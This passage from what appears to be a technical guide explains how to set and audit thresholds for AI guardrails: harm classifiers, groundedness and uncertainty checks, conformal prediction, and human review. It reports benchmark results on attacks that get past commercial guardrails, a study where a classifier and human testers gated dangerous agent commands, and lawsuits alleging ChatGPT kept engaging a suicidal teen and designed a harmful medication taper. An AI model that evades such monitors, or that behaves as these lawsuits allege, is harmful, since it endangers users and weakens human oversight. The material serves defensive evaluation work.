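A threshold of 0.02 gives the lowest loss, as the formula predicts. Engineers compare guard models using the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false alarm rate for every threshold. A better guard model has a higher curve, while changing the threshold only moves the system to another point on the same curve.

Many teams find it easier to agree on a daily limit for false alarms than on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the owners will tolerate 2,000 false alarms a day, they can choose the lowest threshold that stays within that limit, which is 0.1 among these four. Recall is then 66%, and the threshold implies that a miss is only nine times as bad as a false alarm. Owners who believe a miss is 50 times as bad should either allow more false alarms or pay for a better guard model.

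Each category needs its own threshold. A sample request in Google's cloud guide turns off the filter for sexual content and blocks hate speech at low and above, harassment at medium and above, and dangerous content only at high. Google suggests that a video game might allow more dangerous content in its dialogue. A medicines assistant needs different settings. If its owner chose the strictest threshold for every category, it could turn away patients who ask about erectile dysfunction, because Microsoft's low level for sexual content includes medical prescriptions and diagnosis.

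Some harms fall outside the categories for which a threshold can be set. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports on a lawsuit in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that kept her alive. Such a schedule contains no hate, sex or violence, and probably no sign of self-harm. This may be the most important kind of harm for a medicines assistant's filters to miss. To catch it, the owners would need a guard model trained for it, or one that applies a policy written as text.

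### Why rare harms leave the estimate uncertain

A random sample of 20,000 messages from the assistant would contain only about 20 harmful ones. If the guard model catches 19 of them, its measured recall is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 76% to 99%. If it caught 190 out of 200, the interval would narrow to between 91% and 97%. Finding 200 harmful messages by random sampling would mean labelling about 200,000, which would take nearly 1,700 hours at half a minute each.

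Teams reduce the work by labelling more of the high-scoring messages and weighting the results to match the traffic. This gives a good estimate of false alarms but not of misses, which lie among the low scores. In the example above, 985,700 messages score below 0.005 and 80 of them are harmful. A sample of 10,000 of these has a 44% chance of containing no harmful messages. By a standard rule of thumb, when a sample of *n* items contains no harmful ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Here that allows for up to 296 harmful messages, so the recall at a threshold of 0.005 could be anywhere from 76% to 100%, and reporting it as a single figure would be misleading.

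### Why thresholds age

A threshold suits the traffic, models and policy a team tested it on. If news coverage of an overdose triples the share of the assistant's users who are at risk, a message that the guard model scores at 0.01 will have a true probability of about 0.03. That is above a threshold of 0.02, but the model will still return 0.01, so the message's score will stay below the threshold.

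A new version of the assistant's model can have a similar effect, because an output check scores whatever the model writes. Google's cloud guide shows two sample results for a request to list disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The filter blocks one reply, which has a harassment probability of 0.72, and passes the other, which has a probability of 0.0003. The two code samples name different versions of Gemini, although replies can also vary within a version. Google doesn't change the filter for models it has already released but may change it for later ones, so an upgrade can replace the model and the filter at the same time.

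A policy change makes some old labels wrong. If the owners decide that verified nurses may be told which doses are toxic to children, some answers that were labelled harmful last year become acceptable, and the team has to relabel them before it can test the threshold again. It helps to record the versions of the model, filter and policy behind each threshold, and to repeat the test when any of them changes. Between tests, a sudden change in the daily number of flags can warn of a problem, but it doesn't identify the cause.

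### Safety against usefulness in commercial guardrails

Kumar and colleagues tested 22 guardrail configurations: five open-source classifiers, five commercial services, and four language models with three prompts each. Five datasets contained attacks, and another five contained ordinary requests or harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The researchers reported an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only when both are perfect.

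| Guardrail | F1 on harmless look-alikes (PHTest) | F1 on attacks (SAGE) | Average delay on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 1.000 | 0.010 | 0.07 s |
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.938 | 0.922 | 0.20 s |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.896 | 0.835 | 0.28 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, simple prompt | 0.963 | 0.925 | 0.42 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning prompt | 0.821 | 0.983 | 1.86 s |

If every item in SAGE is harmful, as seems likely, Azure's F1 of 0.010 means it caught about 1 attack in 200. Azure had a perfect result on the harmless prompts, but so would a filter that never blocks anything. It may have missed so many attacks partly because its four harm categories leave out fraud and hacking, and Microsoft sells jailbreak detection as a separate control. Bedrock did well on SAGE, but its F1 was only 0.112 on a popular collection of harmless role-playing prompts, which by the same reasoning means it let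 through only about 6% of them.

The two Gemini rows differ only in the prompt, so comparing them is the closest the study comes to moving a threshold. On the same assumption about the datasets, asking the model to reason step by step raised the share of attacks caught from 86% to 97%, and raised false alarms on the look-alikes from 7% to 30%. For the medicines assistant, whose users constantly ask harmless questions that sound alarming, the extra false alarms could outweigh the extra attacks caught. The slowest configuration, Mistral Large with the reasoning prompt, took more than eight seconds per attack. Cost also matters, and Cyril's *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (2026) includes it in a comparison of Jev decision models with Red Hat's guardrails.

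Kumar and colleagues conclude from these results that every gain in safety, usefulness or speed brings a loss elsewhere, but their figures don't support so strong a claim. Enkrypt AI's service beat Guardrails AI's on all ten datasets and took about a seventh of the time, though all five researchers work for Enkrypt AI, so the size of that win needs an independent check. The trade-off between safety and usefulness is unavoidable when only the threshold of a single imperfect guard model changes, but a customer who switches to a better model can improve both. The tables also show each system at only one setting, so a customer can't use them to determine whether a poor result comes from the guard model or its threshold. Vendors have since replaced many of the models.

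Some errors will survive any choice of threshold, because where a guard model scores harmless messages above harmful ones, only a better model can separate them. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services, from Amazon, Google, Jigsaw, Microsoft and OpenAI, with about five million queries built from four datasets. The services often relied on words for a group, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They flagged too much counter-speech, too many reclaimed slurs and too much harmless text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also missed hate speech expressed in coded language, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. Raising the threshold would spare more of the harmless text but miss more of the coded hate, and lowering it would do the reverse.

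### Scores without consequences: Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, are suing OpenAI. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that the company's moderation system scored every message and image in real time and flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 allegedly scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The parents also allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although the systems automatically refused requests for copyrighted text.

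OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam's death in a court filing of 25 November 2025, calling it a tragedy that ChatGPT had not caused, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said in the filing that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts years before he first used it. The Raines sued in San Francisco Superior Court. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI there on 1 December 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026), published the same day, treats the company's legal responsibility as unresolved.

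Both sides' figures could be accurate, because a model can recommend a helpline while a separate classifier records scores that trigger no action. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, a detection in ChatGPT typically leads to a warning or a blocked reply. The parents allege that, from May 2024, the company instead instructed the model never to "change or quit the conversation" when a user discussed self-harm.

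There is a reasonable argument for such an instruction. The cost formula assumes that a correct block does no harm, but ending a conversation with a suicidal person may leave them alone at the worst moment. This is a reason not to end the conversation, but a high score could instead bring in a human reviewer, or stop the model from discussing methods while it continues to talk. The risk of false alarms would not justify doing nothing either, given the alleged figures. If the scores were calibrated, at least 99 of the 181 messages above 50% would be genuine on average.

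The parents also allege that the last image Adam uploaded, which showed preparations for his death, received a self-harm score of 0%. If so, no threshold on that score could have helped, but a rule that counted flags over time might have. By the complaint's figures, a rule requiring human review after ten flags in a week would have applied to him by April. Before adopting such a rule, OpenAI would need to find out how many novelists, nurses and bereaved relatives also reach ten flags in a week.

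## Thresholds on factual support, uncertainty and relevance

A harm filter would probably pass the advice "Leave one hour between doses", even if the medicine's leaflet specifies four hours. An answer can also be accurate but useless because it addresses a different question. Many systems therefore also set thresholds on how well the retrieved documents support an answer, how uncertain the model is, and how closely the text relates to the permitted subjects. Higher scores are better for support and relevance, so the system blocks text that scores below the threshold.

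### Checking an answer against its sources

A support check, also called a groundedness check, first splits the answer into claims. For each claim, a model decides whether the retrieved text entails it, meaning the claim must be true if the text is. The software then combines these verdicts into a score. The service described in Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* treats each sentence as a claim and returns a number from 0 to 1, roughly the share of claims that are supported. A partly true claim counts as unsupported. In one sample answer, the first sentence names the right director for *Titanic*, but the second lists the film's stars as Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet. Pitt wasn't in the film, so the second sentence counts as unsupported and the answer scores 0.54.

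Suppose someone asks the medicines assistant how to take 500 mg paracetamol tablets, and the model drafts an answer with five claims.

| Claim in the draft | Does the leaflet support it? |
|---|---|
| Adults can take one or two tablets at a time | Yes |
| Leave at least four hours between doses | Yes |
| Take no more than eight tablets in 24 hours | Yes |
| Do not take other products containing paracetamol | Yes |
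| You can drink as much alcohol as you like | No |

The score is 4/5, or 0.8. With a threshold of 0.9, the system blocks the draft or has the model write another. The threshold catches the unsupported claim only because the answer is short. An answer with ten claims could include the same sentence about alcohol, score 9/10 and pass. The owners can avoid this by requiring every claim about doses or interactions to pass separately, but then each claim gives the checker another chance to reject a good answer by mistake. If it wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and these errors are independent, it will reject 23% of fully supported answers with five claims and 40% of those with ten.

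A support score of 0.8 doesn't mean the answer has an 80% chance of being right. The owners can't use it in the cost formula for harm scores until they have measured how often answers with that score are wrong.

Deleting only the unsupported claim would keep the other four claims. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares three ways of repairing answers that a detector had flagged for hallucination (content that is false or has no basis in the source). All three reduced hallucination, according to automatic judges. But the repairs also changed 83.5% of the answers that the benchmark lists as clean, and the verifier's precision was only 0.40. A repair tool can also get an excellent score on this kind of measure just by deleting enough of the answer. In the example, deleting the warning about other paracetamol products along with the claim about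 alcohol would still score a perfect 3/3 but make the answer more dangerous.

### Supported but wrong, correct but unsupported

A support check can't detect that the source is the wrong one. If a parent asks about a four-year-old and the search returns the adult leaflet, the assistant can copy the adult dose accurately and score 1.0. An outdated leaflet causes the same problem. The system should therefore check during retrieval that the leaflet's drug, strength, age group and date fit the question.

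The check can also reject a correct answer because its wording differs from the source. If the leaflet sets a limit of eight 500 mg tablets a day, "no more than 4 grams a day" is correct, but the leaflet may never mention grams. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes two versions of the company's check. The default, Classic, lowers the score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. The Standard version allows for both, and AWS suggests a starting threshold of 0.7 for uses that involve them. Because the same answer can score differently in the two versions, customers who switch need to test their thresholds again.

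### How well support detectors work

In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) at Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University tested several detectors on errors that arose naturally. They collected 3,224 answers that three language models had written from supplied documents. Human annotators found that 35% of the answers included something the source contradicted or didn't mention. The best detector, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a plain instruction to judge each answer, caught 82% of the faulty answers, and 60% of its flags were correct, for an F1 score of 0.69. No detector reached 0.7 on this collection or on two older ones with natural errors. But a fine-tuned detector scored 0.996 on a collection where a model had been told to make errors, so buyers should ask where the errors in a vendor's test came from.

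Long sources made the task harder. Claude's F1 fell from 0.71 with sources under 1,000 characters to 0.62 with those over 5,000, while the fine-tuned detector's fell from 0.73 to 0.50. Many medicine leaflets are longer than 5,000 characters.

These results imply that Claude flagged about 29% of the sound answers. If 5% of the medicines assistant's answers were faulty and the same rates applied, only about 13% of the flags would be right. The real figure could be higher, since Chen and colleagues chose questions likely to produce errors.

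Newer models don't necessarily solve the problem. In *SIRIN* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini had an F1 of 0.60 on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, one of those older collections. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 0.62 there. A small Qwen3 model trained for the task scored 0.71.

### Measuring the model's uncertainty

When there is no source to check an answer against, a system can look for signs that the model was uncertain. The sign that takes the least computation is the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, but the product shrinks as answers get longer, so developers usually average the logarithms of the probabilities instead. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36, while averaging the logarithms and converting back to a probability gives 0.71 per token.

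A low probability may mean that the model has little basis for its answer, or only that there are many ways to phrase it. "Four hours", "4 hours" and "every four hours" share the probability of a single meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by measuring uncertainty over meanings. Their method has three steps:

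1. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness. The researchers used ten answers.
2. A language model compares the answers and groups together those that entail each other.
3. The software computes the entropy of the groups,

SE = −Σ P(*c*) ln P(*c*),

where P(*c*) is the probability of meaning *c*. This is the combined probability of the answers in the group, rescaled so that all the groups add up to 1. If the token probabilities aren't available, the share of answers in each group works about as well.

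Suppose the medicines assistant generates ten answers to a question about how long to wait between doses. Seven answers mean four hours, two mean six and one means eight. The semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by this maximum, which here gives 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the result is above a chosen threshold, the assistant could refer the user to a pharmacist.

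The grouping can go wrong. In one example, the model sometimes dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998. The method counted these as different meanings and raised a false alarm.

Farquhar and colleagues measured performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed from the raw wording. Results were less favourable in a later comparison, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets. The table gives the range across four open models for question answering.

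| Detector | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's own estimate, in words | 0.62–0.68 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities of one answer | 0.67–0.76 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | Agreement among several answers | 0.63–0.74 |
| Semantic entropy | Groups of answers with the same meaning | 0.59–0.66 |
| SAPLMA | The model's internal activations, with labelled training data | 0.74–0.81 |

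Perplexity, which needs no extra answers, beat semantic entropy on all four models. Li and colleagues sampled five answers instead of ten and used different models, so this isn't a strict replication, but it is still a good reason to try token probabilities first. SAPLMA did best, but it needs the model's activations, which a company renting a closed model through an API can't access.

Agreement among answers doesn't reveal errors that the model makes consistently. If its training data repeated an outdated dose many times, the model may give that dose ten times out of ten, with a semantic entropy of 0. Farquhar and colleagues state explicitly that their method cannot detect such errors. This is a strong reason to check the medicines assistant's answers against a current leaflet, however confident the model seems.

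### Keeping to the subject

Relevance checks usually rely on embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, or vector, and texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. The software compares two vectors **a** and **b** by their cosine similarity,

cos(**a**, **b**) = **a** · **b** / (|**a**| |**b**|),

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) uses a threshold on the similarity between the system prompt and the user's message as one of its baselines for detecting off-topic requests.

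An assistant for railway engineers, described in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026), compares the question with each retrieved passage and rejects the question if the average similarity is below 0.3. It then compares the answer with the passages and requires an average of at least 0.5. Averaging can reject a good question. If one passage answers it exactly and scores 0.7, but three others score 0.1, the average is 0.25. AWS's relevance check, which compares the answer with the user's question, can be too lenient because it processes the answer in chunks and accepts all of it if any chunk is relevant. An answer that starts on topic and then moves off it can still pass.

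Similarity of subject is weak evidence that a text is true or safe. "Take one tablet" and "take ten tablets" are about the same subject and probably have similar embeddings. A question about how many tablets would be fatal is also about medicines, so the assistant still needs a harm score.

### DoorDash's support assistant

The delivery company DoorDash uses similarity as a first check on factual support because it takes little compute. Its assistant helps delivery workers, called Dashers, with problems on the job. *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system summarizes the problem from the conversation, finds similar past cases, and gives the model the help articles that resolved them.

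DoorDash first tried a more sophisticated guardrail but found it too slow and expensive. In the version it adopted, a program slides a window along the source articles and measures how closely the draft reply matches each segment. If no segment matches closely, a language model receives the draft, the articles and the conversation, and checks whether the draft is supported by the articles, fits the conversation and complies with company policy. If the draft fails, the system can try again or hand the case to a human agent. DoorDash reports that the guardrail cut hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99% in an assistant that helps thousands of Dashers a day.

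The company gives no starting rates and no count of good answers that the guardrail rejected, so an outsider can't calculate its recall or precision. A draft that copies an article but drops the word "not" could match the article closely enough to skip the language model. That risk may be tolerable for a question about a missing order, but not for one about a drug dose.

Some errors began in the help articles, and DoorDash's staff rewrote misleading passages. Later, in *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale*, Warne, Gong and colleagues (2026) reported another 90% reduction from giving the support chatbot a structured case summary instead of raw logs. They measured the reduction in simulated conversations and report that it carried over to live traffic. Neither account states its baseline, so the two figures can't be multiplied to get a 99% reduction. The later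 result suggests that improving the model's input can help as much as checking its output.

### Choosing a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

DoorDash doesn't report how it chose its similarity threshold. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets a threshold from labelled examples so that the expected error rate stays below a chosen limit. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies it to the claims in an answer.

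Suppose the owners of the medicines assistant will accept a false claim in at most 10% of answers. They collect 99 typical questions, score every claim in the assistant's answers, and have pharmacists mark the false ones. For each answer, they note the highest score of any false claim, because deleting everything up to that score would leave only true claims. An answer with no false claims gets 0. They sort the 99 numbers from lowest to highest and use the 90th as the threshold. The assistant then deletes every claim that scores at or below it.

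If the next question is of the same kind as the others, the number for its answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. There is therefore a 90% chance that it falls in the lowest 90 places, in which case the threshold removes every false claim. In general, with *n* examples and an error limit α, the threshold is the number in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Mohri and Hashimoto used the method to raise the share of GPT-4's short biographies with no false claims from 30% to 80%, while keeping most of the claims.

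The guarantee holds on average over all questions. If a tenth of the questions concern children, the assistant could fail on 55% of those and 5% of the rest and still meet the 10% limit. An answer also counts as a success if the filter removes every claim. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that strict limits often produced empty or useless answers. They also found that small entailment models scored claims at least as well as large language models while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

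The method assumes that the calibration cases and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as if they had been shuffled together. New kinds of question break this assumption. In *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026), a threshold set on arithmetic problems for a 5% error rate had an error rate of 14.8% on another collection of mathematics problems. The guarantee also doesn't cover types of error that the pharmacists overlook when they label the cases.

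### Changing the model behind the threshold

A threshold can become unreliable when the model's scores change, even if the questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small models on multiple-choice questions, with thresholds meant to keep the right answer in the model's list of candidates 90% of the time. With the same settings in calibration and use, the list included the right answer 90.2% of the time. The average fell to 63.9%, and the worst case was 50.8%, when the calibration settings differed only in temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, and the numerical precision of the model's parameters. An operations team might change either setting to save memory or adjust the style of the answers, without suspecting that it affects a safety check.

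Replacing the model is even riskier. *HALT* (2026) describes a detector that uses token probabilities. The detector's F1 fell from 0.67 on the Llama model that supplied its training data to 0.54 on a Qwen model, because the two model families show uncertainty differently. In a small pilot for *CHORD* (2026), three detectors that use a model's internal activations fell to near-chance accuracy on other models.

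A detector can avoid much of this by using a separate model to read the finished text. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) found that a single detector of this kind worked for answers from six models. Leaving one of the six out of the training data lowered AUROC by only about 0.02. But AUROC measures only how well the detector ranks faulty answers above sound ones. The scores may still shift with a new model, so the owners should recheck the threshold on labelled answers from that model.

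## Human review

Human reviewers decide what happens to a particular message, answer or account. They can approve each answer before it goes out, decide only the cases that an automatic check has escalated, or review past decisions through random samples and appeals. The pharmacists who label false claims to help set a threshold have a separate role and never deal with the people who asked the questions.

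Approval before release gives reviewers the most control and takes the most labour. Spending two minutes on each of the medicines assistant's 1,000,000 daily messages would take 33,333 hours a day, or about 5,600 pharmacists working six hours each. Approval therefore suits services with far fewer answers, especially where a professional is already talking to the client. Reviewing only escalated cases takes much less labour, but the reviewers never see harmful messages that the automatic check missed.

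Random samples can uncover those misses, but too late to help the people affected. Appeals mostly uncover false alarms, because someone who got the harmful answer they wanted has no reason to complain. In the first section's example, the check wrongly flagged 9,990 harmless messages a day. If 2% of the senders appealed, staff would have about 200 appeals a day to read, which would take less than seven hours. Someone other than the first reviewer should decide each appeal, preferably without knowing who made the first decision or why.

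### How a case moves through a queue

A case enters the review queue when something flags it. For the medicines assistant, this could be a score in the grey zone, a user report, or a count of flags over several days. Such a count might have brought Adam Raine's messages to a person's attention.

The software should then rank the cases by how bad the harm could be, how likely it is, and how soon a reviewer would have to decide to make a difference. If cases were reviewed in order of arrival, a message from someone who has just taken an overdose could wait behind an hour's worth of less urgent questions. A case's rank should also rise the longer it waits, or reviewers may never get to the least urgent ones.

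The information reviewers can see matters as much as who they are. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained staff assess flagged content together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. A reviewer who read only the latest message from the Ash user with the private code for self-harm would have seen a few shapes and colours. Automatic checks of prescriptions also handle context poorly. The UK government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI) tested a system called Medguard on 277 patient cases that experts had reviewed. *Building better frontline services*, i.AI's report, says that Medguard detected every known prescribing problem but raised false alarms in 17% of patients. It both found all the relevant problems and recommended the right actions in only 46.9% of cases, mainly because it reasoned poorly about the individual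 patient.

A pharmacist reviewing the same cases would want the patient's age, other medicines and kidney function. Each detail exposes more private health information to a stranger, so a sensible screen shows the conversation first and requires a reason before the reviewer can open anything else. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality.

The reviewer then chooses from a fixed set of decisions. OpenAI's reviewers can find a violation, dismiss or deprioritize the case, or escalate it for a more detailed review. A user found in violation can lose their account, and a small number of cases go to an investigation that may lead to a police referral. The medicines assistant needs milder options, such as releasing the draft, editing it, or replacing it with the poison centre's number. It also needs a "can't tell" option, because a reviewer without one has to guess,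 and the system will record that guess as a real judgment.

Engineers can use each reviewer's decision as a training label, recorded with the reviewer's reason and the version of the policy in force that day. These labels cover only messages the guard model flagged, so a new version trained on them alone learns nothing about what the old version missed. Having reviewers also label a random sample of unflagged messages helps with this. If the screen shows the guard model's score, reviewers may simply agree with it, and the model is then trained on its own output. Hiding the score until the reviewer has decided avoids most of this problem.

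### How many reviewers a queue needs

The check in the first section's example flagged 10,940 messages a day. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take about 365 hours, or 61 reviewers reading for six hours each. To have 61 reviewers at work every day, the service would need a staff of 86, assuming a five-day week and nobody on holiday.

Even 61 reviewers are too few. They can decide 10,980 cases a day, only 40 more than usually arrive. If flags rise by 20% for a single day, 2,148 cases will be left over, and the team will need almost eight weeks to catch up. With 70 reviewers, the same surge would leave 528 cases, which they would clear the next day. This spare capacity keeps urgent cases from waiting, though managers may be tempted to cut it when they see staff without work.

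Reviewers also make mistakes. The automatic check catches 950 of the 1,000 harmful messages, and if reviewers recognise 90% of those, the two together catch 855. Review then lowers recall from 95% to about 86% while removing most of the false alarms. This may well be worthwhile, but a company that reports only the automatic check's recall will overstate how many harmful messages it stops.

### When a case is worth a person's time

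The cost formula for thresholds can be extended to decide which cases deserve review. The system should send a case to a person when the expected cost of the best automatic decision exceeds the cost of the review plus the expected cost of the person's errors. With *p*, C_FN and C_FP as before, the condition is

min(*p* × C_FN, (1 − *p*) × C_FP) > C_R + *p* × *m* × C_FN + (1 − *p*) × *a* × C_FP.

C_R is the cost of one review, including any harm from the delay. The reviewer wrongly allows a share *m* of harmful cases and wrongly blocks a share *a* of harmless ones.

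Suppose again that a miss counts as 50 units of harm and a false alarm as 1. Each review counts as 0.2 units, and the pharmacists who review the messages allow 10% of the harmful ones and block 5% of the harmless ones.

| Calibrated score | Best automatic decision | Its expected cost | Expected cost with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Allow | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | Allow | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.02 | Block | 0.98 | 0.35 |
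| 0.1 | Block | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | Block | 0.50 | 2.73 |

Review is worthwhile for scores between about 0.006 and 0.13. These are the two thresholds of the grey zone, so the owners can calculate them instead of guessing. The last row shows that it is better to block a message with an even chance of being harmful than to send it for review. Blocking it causes an average loss of only half a unit, whereas a pharmacist would release one in ten of the harmful messages, with a loss of 50 units each.

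On the invented day used earlier to compare thresholds, 12,500 messages scored between 0.005 and 0.1, and 260 of them were harmful. Reviewing them all would take 70 pharmacists and lower the day's total cost from 13,460 units to about 9,550. If the owners can afford only ten pharmacists, they should have them read the 1,800 messages scoring closest to 0.02, where allowing and blocking cost nearly the same and a second opinion saves the most.

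Delay can change whether review is worthwhile. If the toddler's parent has to wait 20 minutes for a pharmacist, C_R may be larger than any possible benefit from the review. The assistant should show the poison centre's number at once, whatever the score, and the reviewer should decide only whether to add anything.

### The 1,053-tester study

The rule depends heavily on *m*, and a large experiment suggests that *m* is very high for some kinds of review. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run commands on a user's computer and used to ask permission for many of them. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing these requests by default with "auto mode", in which a classifier decides whether each action may go ahead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the company's evidence.

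A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request did no damage.

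The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having people check every command the classifier allowed would have raised the share of harmful commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers blocked just 6 of the 116 harmful commands that it let through. It would also have required a permission request for every harmless command the classifier allowed.

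The testers also got worse during a session. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but some of the drop could instead come from differences in which testers got that far, because people who approve everything without reading reach 50 requests sooner.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and gains when customers let it work without interruption, so it had an interest in this result. The testers were paid to finish tasks in a test environment, and developers working on their own projects, with their own databases at stake, might read more carefully. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the experiment, and a classifier that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053.

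The paper's data from ordinary use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Users approve 97% of permission requests, which could be appropriate if nearly all the commands are harmless. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole piece of work, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Some users must have rejected plans that were safe but not what they wanted. Even so, the gap suggests that people exercise judgement when a request is rare, understandable and connected to something they care about. A permission request usually interrupts them with one line of code whose purpose they have to work out.

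Many Claude Code users had stopped reviewing commands. By June 2026, about half of those on the command line had written rules that approve certain commands automatically, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Using a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences between users or their projects could explain part of the gap.

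If the medicines assistant's pharmacists missed 86% of harmful messages, as the testers did with dangerous commands, the deferral rule would never send them a case. At a score of 0.02, the expected loss would be 1.11 units for review and 0.98 for blocking. There is no particular reason to expect pharmacists to do that badly with questions about medicines, but the owners need to measure their miss rate. They can use the study's method of occasionally slipping known harmful cases into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and auto mode goes back to asking permission after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

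### Rare targets and persuasive suggestions

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for target objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In Anthropic's experiment, a tester who had answered 50 requests had not yet seen a planted danger, so the low rate late in a session is less surprising. Airport scanners counter this effect by inserting fictitious weapons into images of real luggage, which gives screeners more to find and lets supervisors check who is still paying attention.

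Human review is also vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Expertise helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misclassified many mammograms that they would probably have got right without the suggestions.

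The way a case is presented can influence the reviewer's decision. A reviewer who sees a message under a red banner reading "94% likely harmful", or a fluent draft with an "approve" button, is also seeing a suggested decision. Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the suggestion takes longer, so the system's owners could require it for only a random tenth of cases. Comparing the results with the rest would show how much the display influences decisions.

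### Caddy at Citizens Advice

The available evidence suggests that approval works better when reviewers already check that kind of answer as part of their job. At Citizens Advice, a network of charities in England and Wales that helps people with problems such as debt, benefits and housing, trainee advisers have always taken difficult questions to supervisors. The charity's Greater Manchester branch built Caddy, an assistant that drafts answers to these questions, and later developed it with i.AI.

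Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes how the charity's advisers use Caddy, an AI assistant. An adviser with a client asks Caddy a question, and Caddy searches the government's website and the charity's own guidance. It sends a draft answer with links to a supervisor, who can add corrections and then approves or rejects the draft. The adviser receives the approved answer with the supervisor's comments and explains it to the client in their own words. Two people have then read the answer before the client hears it, and one of them, the adviser, knows the client's circumstances.

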